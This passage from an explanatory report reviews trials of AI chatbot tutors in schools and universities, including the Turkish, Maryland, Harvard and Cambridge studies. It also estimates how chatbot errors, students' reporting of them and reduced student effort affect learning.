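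The groups had only 9 to 16 students, and chance could explain these differences. None of the effects was significant on the likelihood-ratio tests that Stamatakis and colleagues preferred for samples of this size, although two were significant on an alternative test. About 30% of the students in the courses agreed to take part, and they may have been unusually keen.

Even so, we would expect this pattern if students partly defer to a chatbot. Deferring helps a student only on questions where the chatbot is more likely to be right than the student is. A strong student could therefore lose marks by following a chatbot that scores fairly well overall.

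Some of the influence may also have lasted. In visual data analysis, the students who had seen GPT-4o's answers first still agreed with it on 79.5% of options when they retook the test without them, compared with 65% for students who never saw the answers.

### Warnings and shorter replies

If students trust fluent replies too much, making the chatbot sound less certain might help. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this and also tried shorter replies.

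Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every reply can also discourage students from accepting correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal has to be more credible, and that learners need something to keep them working when they stop using the chatbot. This supports crediting specific warnings but not standard notices, as in the scoring rule for a study aid described earlier.

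Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, perhaps because the bad step was easier to spot in less text. But they didn't lead learners to consult other resources more often, so they would do little to help a student who has to look up a fact to discover that it is false.

### How many errors would a course produce?

Suppose that 300 students each ask a course chatbot 40 questions during a semester, that 5% of its answers are wrong, and that students report 15% of the wrong answers they meet:

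$$300 \times 40 \times 0.05 = 600 \text{ wrong answers}$$

$$600 \times (1 - 0.15) = 510 \text{ unreported}$$

The average student meets two wrong answers. If the errors are independent, 87% of the students, or about 260, meet at least one.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The 5% is an illustration. It lies between the 7% that Herklotz and colleagues found in GPT-4's exam feedback in Munich and the roughly 2.6% per message implied by the *EduWild* study. A team should put in the rate from its own test.
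- Every question counts equally. In practice, a few difficult topics may produce most of the errors, and the weakest students may ask about those topics most.
- The 15% comes from one experiment with planted errors, a report button and a bonus. Students on an ordinary course have less reason to report anything, so the true rate could well be lower.
- An unreported error isn't necessarily one that the student believed.

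The number of errors matters more here than the reporting rate. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would reduce unreported errors from 510 to 102, while raising the reporting rate alone from 15% to 50% would reduce them only to 300.

Reports are nevertheless useful to a course team, because students often ask the same things. Suppose the 600 wrong answers consist of 60 different mistakes, each of which reaches ten students. The chance that none of the ten reports a given mistake is

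$$0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$$

The team would then hear about 48 of the 60 mistakes and could warn the whole class. This estimate is optimistic, because a mistake that convinces one student will tend to convince the others.

The statistics experiment, in which errors lowered practice accuracy by about 35 percentage points, also allows a rough estimate of the harm. If each of the 600 wrong answers affected one practice problem to the same extent, students would get about 210 more problems wrong out of 12,000, or fewer than one per student. That harm matters, especially if it falls mostly on students who are already struggling, but it is small enough that other effects of the chatbot, such as how much work students do themselves, could easily outweigh it.

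### Wrong answers or less effort?

A well-known trial in Turkish high schools shows how hard it is to tell whether harm to students comes from wrong answers or from reduced effort. Bastani and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. The Hechinger Report described the results from a 2024 draft called "Generative AI Can Harm Learning".

Teachers first reviewed a topic with the whole class. Classes then practised problems with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version set up as a tutor, or without AI, and afterwards took a test. The researchers repeated this for four topics.

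Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and scored about the same on the test. Yet the ChatGPT users didn't think they had learned less, and the tutor users thought they had done significantly better.

Ordinary ChatGPT was often wrong. It got the arithmetic wrong on 8% of the problems and the method wrong on 42%, so only about half of its answers were correct. The tutor version differed in two ways at once, because the researchers gave it the correct solutions and also told it to offer hints instead of answers. The trial therefore filled only two of the four boxes that one would need to separate the two causes:

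| | Gives the answer when asked | Gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | Test scores 17% lower | Not tested |
| Has the correct solutions | Not tested | Test scores unchanged |

An accurate chatbot that gives students the answers belongs in the lower left box, which has no result. Lecturers need that result most, because a strong general-purpose model is roughly this kind of chatbot for students on a standard course today.

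There is still a good case that reduced effort did most of the harm. The students often just asked ChatGPT for the answer, and the researchers think they used it as a crutch. Practice scores also rose while test scores fell, as one would expect if the chatbot was doing part of the work. If wrong answers had been the main problem, practice scores should have fallen too, as they did in the statistics experiment. ChatGPT's errors may have added to the harm, but they don't explain this pattern by themselves.

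### The Maryland trial

The largest university trial reports a different kind of harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, in courses ranging from English to biology. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost wanted a study before offering the university's AI assistant to all 40,000 students.

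The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o and retrieved information from course materials the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

In courses where the researchers could compare sections, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely grades are spread). A drop that large would move an average student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 36th. Recorded participation in online activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

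The evidence across all the courses is weaker. The working paper's abstract gives only the matched result for grades, but another version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also reports that grades in the full sample fell by 0.29 standard deviations. That estimate is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. In both samples, the estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to attend university was more than twice that of other students.

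Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that too few students used the assistant for it to have caused effects this large. About 15% of the students with access tried it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and engineering courses. Only two instructors had the assistant in tutoring mode at the end of the semester.

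A short calculation supports this objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the average effect on those students would have to be

$$\frac{-0.29}{0.15} \approx -1.9 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This would move an average student to about the bottom 3% of the class. A few questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to have so large an effect.

Access to the assistant could have affected even students who never opened it. Instructors might have offered less help once they knew it was available, or students might have taken its presence as permission to use other chatbots. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. But they had chosen to use it, so they may already have differed from non-users.

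Chance differences between instructors are another possible explanation. The trial included 2,379 students, but the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, who may differ in how they grade. Participation includes quizzes, discussion posts and assignment submissions, so an instructor who sets fewer of these will have lower recorded participation, whatever the students do with a chatbot. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of these differences, but not those in grading habits.

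The trial also can't show whether wrong answers played a part. Liu, Sweet and colleagues list the data they collected, which cover course performance, online activity, interactions with the assistant and survey responses, but not the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

In about 74% of requests in the trial, students asked for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% concerned practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. This looks more like searching for answers than like tutoring. However, homework scores either didn't change or fell, so the trial doesn't show the pattern seen in Turkey, where better practice results were followed by worse test results.

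The grade result is best treated as a warning whose cause is unknown. The evidence for low uptake is much stronger, and it matters to course teams because an assistant that 85% of students ignore can't improve their learning much, however accurate it is.

### University trials with better results

Other university experiments have found gains or no difference. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to three groups as they prepared for an exam with rewards for good performance. One group had only the textbook material, one could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and one could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read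 first.

The students who had to read first did worse, which does not fit well with the view that easy access to a chatbot makes students lazy. One possible reason is that a student who wants to do well on an imminent exam gains less from collecting answers than one who just wants to finish a worksheet.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) found a much larger benefit in a trial in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The trial compared an AI tutor, designed around research on teaching, with a class in which students take an active part. KQED reported that fewer than 200 students took part in the autumn of 2023 and that they learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, in less time. Harvard is highly selective, so the result may not carry over to other courses.

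*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor that retrieved information from course materials in an introductory marketing course. It found no significant difference in students' interest, confidence or academic performance. Students who used the tutor more often didn't do better either.

None of these trials varied the tutor's accuracy, so they can't show how much a more accurate tutor would have improved the results.

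### Accurate tutors in school mathematics

Two sets of results from mathematics teaching come closer to testing tutors that make few errors. The LearnLM trial described earlier, which involved 165 pupils in UK classrooms and found errors in 0.1% of drafted messages, also measured what pupils learned. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint or a chat session with a human tutor. In each session, the tutor either wrote the messages or checked and sent LearnLM's drafts.

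| Type of help | Corrected the mistake at once | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval (−1.4 to +12.4) includes zero, so the advantage is less certain than *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* suggests when it calls it clear. LearnLM's advantage over prewritten hints is much more certain.

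The human tutors most often changed LearnLM's drafts to adjust the pace, for example when a pupil had understood and was losing patience with further questions. The result therefore applies to an accurate model working with a qualified teacher, and an unsupervised chatbot might have annoyed more pupils. Because the researchers assigned each session separately, the same pupil could have had both kinds of tutor, so the trial can't measure the cumulative effect of either.

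Two studies from Cambridge in December 2026 compared AI with human teaching more directly. Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* that AI tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one tuition from a person. Tes added in *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers said evidence for AI tutors was lacking, though the UK government plans to provide them to disadvantaged pupils.

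The other study appears to be separate. Its lead researcher, Megan Ennion of Cambridge's Faculty of Education, had argued a year earlier that researchers were neglecting how AI tutors affect students' behaviour and psychological engagement (*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, 2025). A Xinhua report on the Chinese site Eastmoney (*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place at one college in England with students aged 16 to 18. The researchers randomly assigned students to Khan Academy's AI tutor, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features off. The students had two 20-minute rounds of difficult mathematics problems. Both the AI and the teachers gave hints but not answers.

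In data from 149 students, those with a teacher solved the most problems. After the second round, students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. Ennion suggests that the AI helped students keep going, while teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and changing their approach. The groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to attempt hard problems later.

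More effort isn't always a good sign here, because students may have had to work harder to understand the AI's hints. The number of problems solved in a session also doesn't measure what students could do a week later.

The results of the trials depend heavily on what the researchers compared the AI with:

| Students | Alternative to the AI | Main result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| School, Turkey | Practice without AI | Lower test scores with ordinary ChatGPT, no difference with the tutor version |
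| School, UK, ages 13–15 | Human tutor | Similar or better, with a tutor checking every message |
| School, England, ages 16–18 | Teacher or web search | Fewer problems solved than with a teacher |
| University, Maryland | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Lower grades, for unclear reasons |
| University, exam preparation | Textbook material only | Higher test scores |
| University, Harvard physics | Active-learning class | More than twice the learning |
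| University, marketing | Conventional teaching | No significant difference |

It is easier for a chatbot tutor to do better than a textbook than to do better than a one-to-one teacher, but the textbook is the more relevant comparison for students who would otherwise study alone. The school results may not carry over to universities, because teachers control when pupils practise and what they use, while university students mostly decide for themselves.

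### Getting students to do the work

If accuracy isn't enough, what the tutor makes students do may matter more. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested this in an online experiment with 400 adults who couldn't yet turn a word problem into an equation. In one problem, 500 feet of fencing goes around a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The right equation is

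$$2x + 2y - 10 = 500$$

A participant might forget the gate and write 2*x* + 2*y* = 500. Depending on the group, the participant would then see only the correct equation, a standard explanation of it, or the standard explanation plus a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about the missing gate. In the fourth group, Gemini withheld the answer and asked questions to guide the participant towards it. The model always had the correct equation, which should have kept its errors rare.

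The explanations tailored to each mistake gave no detectable benefit over the standard one, and neither kind was reliably better than showing only the correct equation. Participants questioned by the tutor resolved 64% of their errors during the conversation and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on test questions like those they had practised. The researchers had predicted no benefit from the questioning.

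The questioning took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. The test also followed soon after three practice problems, and the participants were adults recruited online, averaging about 40 years old. But unlike the Turkish trial, the experiment compares several ways of using the same model, all with the same correct solutions. It suggests that an accurate, well-targeted explanation can add very little if the student only has to read it.

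A tutor that asks questions still depends on students answering them. Asher and colleagues summarise a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 US middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same gain as from Khan Academy practice without generative AI.

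Building the tutor into the exercise may work better than offering it in a chat box. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. FutureEd reports that pupils without AI who made a mistake saw a worked example, which they could easily skim. The AI tutor took pupils through the mistake step by step, and the researchers think this is why it helped.

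A course team could look for a learning effect among its own students, but it would need a lot of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each of two groups needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

students. For the 0.24 that Asher and colleagues found, this is about 270 in each group, or 540 in all. A test at the start of the course reduces the number, because the team can then allow for what students already knew. If scores on the first test correlate at 0.7 with scores on the last, the team needs only about half as many students, and a course of 300 would be just large enough. This works only if the team assigns students individually. Assigning whole seminar groups would bring back the problem of the Maryland trial, in which a difference between teachers can look like an effect of the chatbot.
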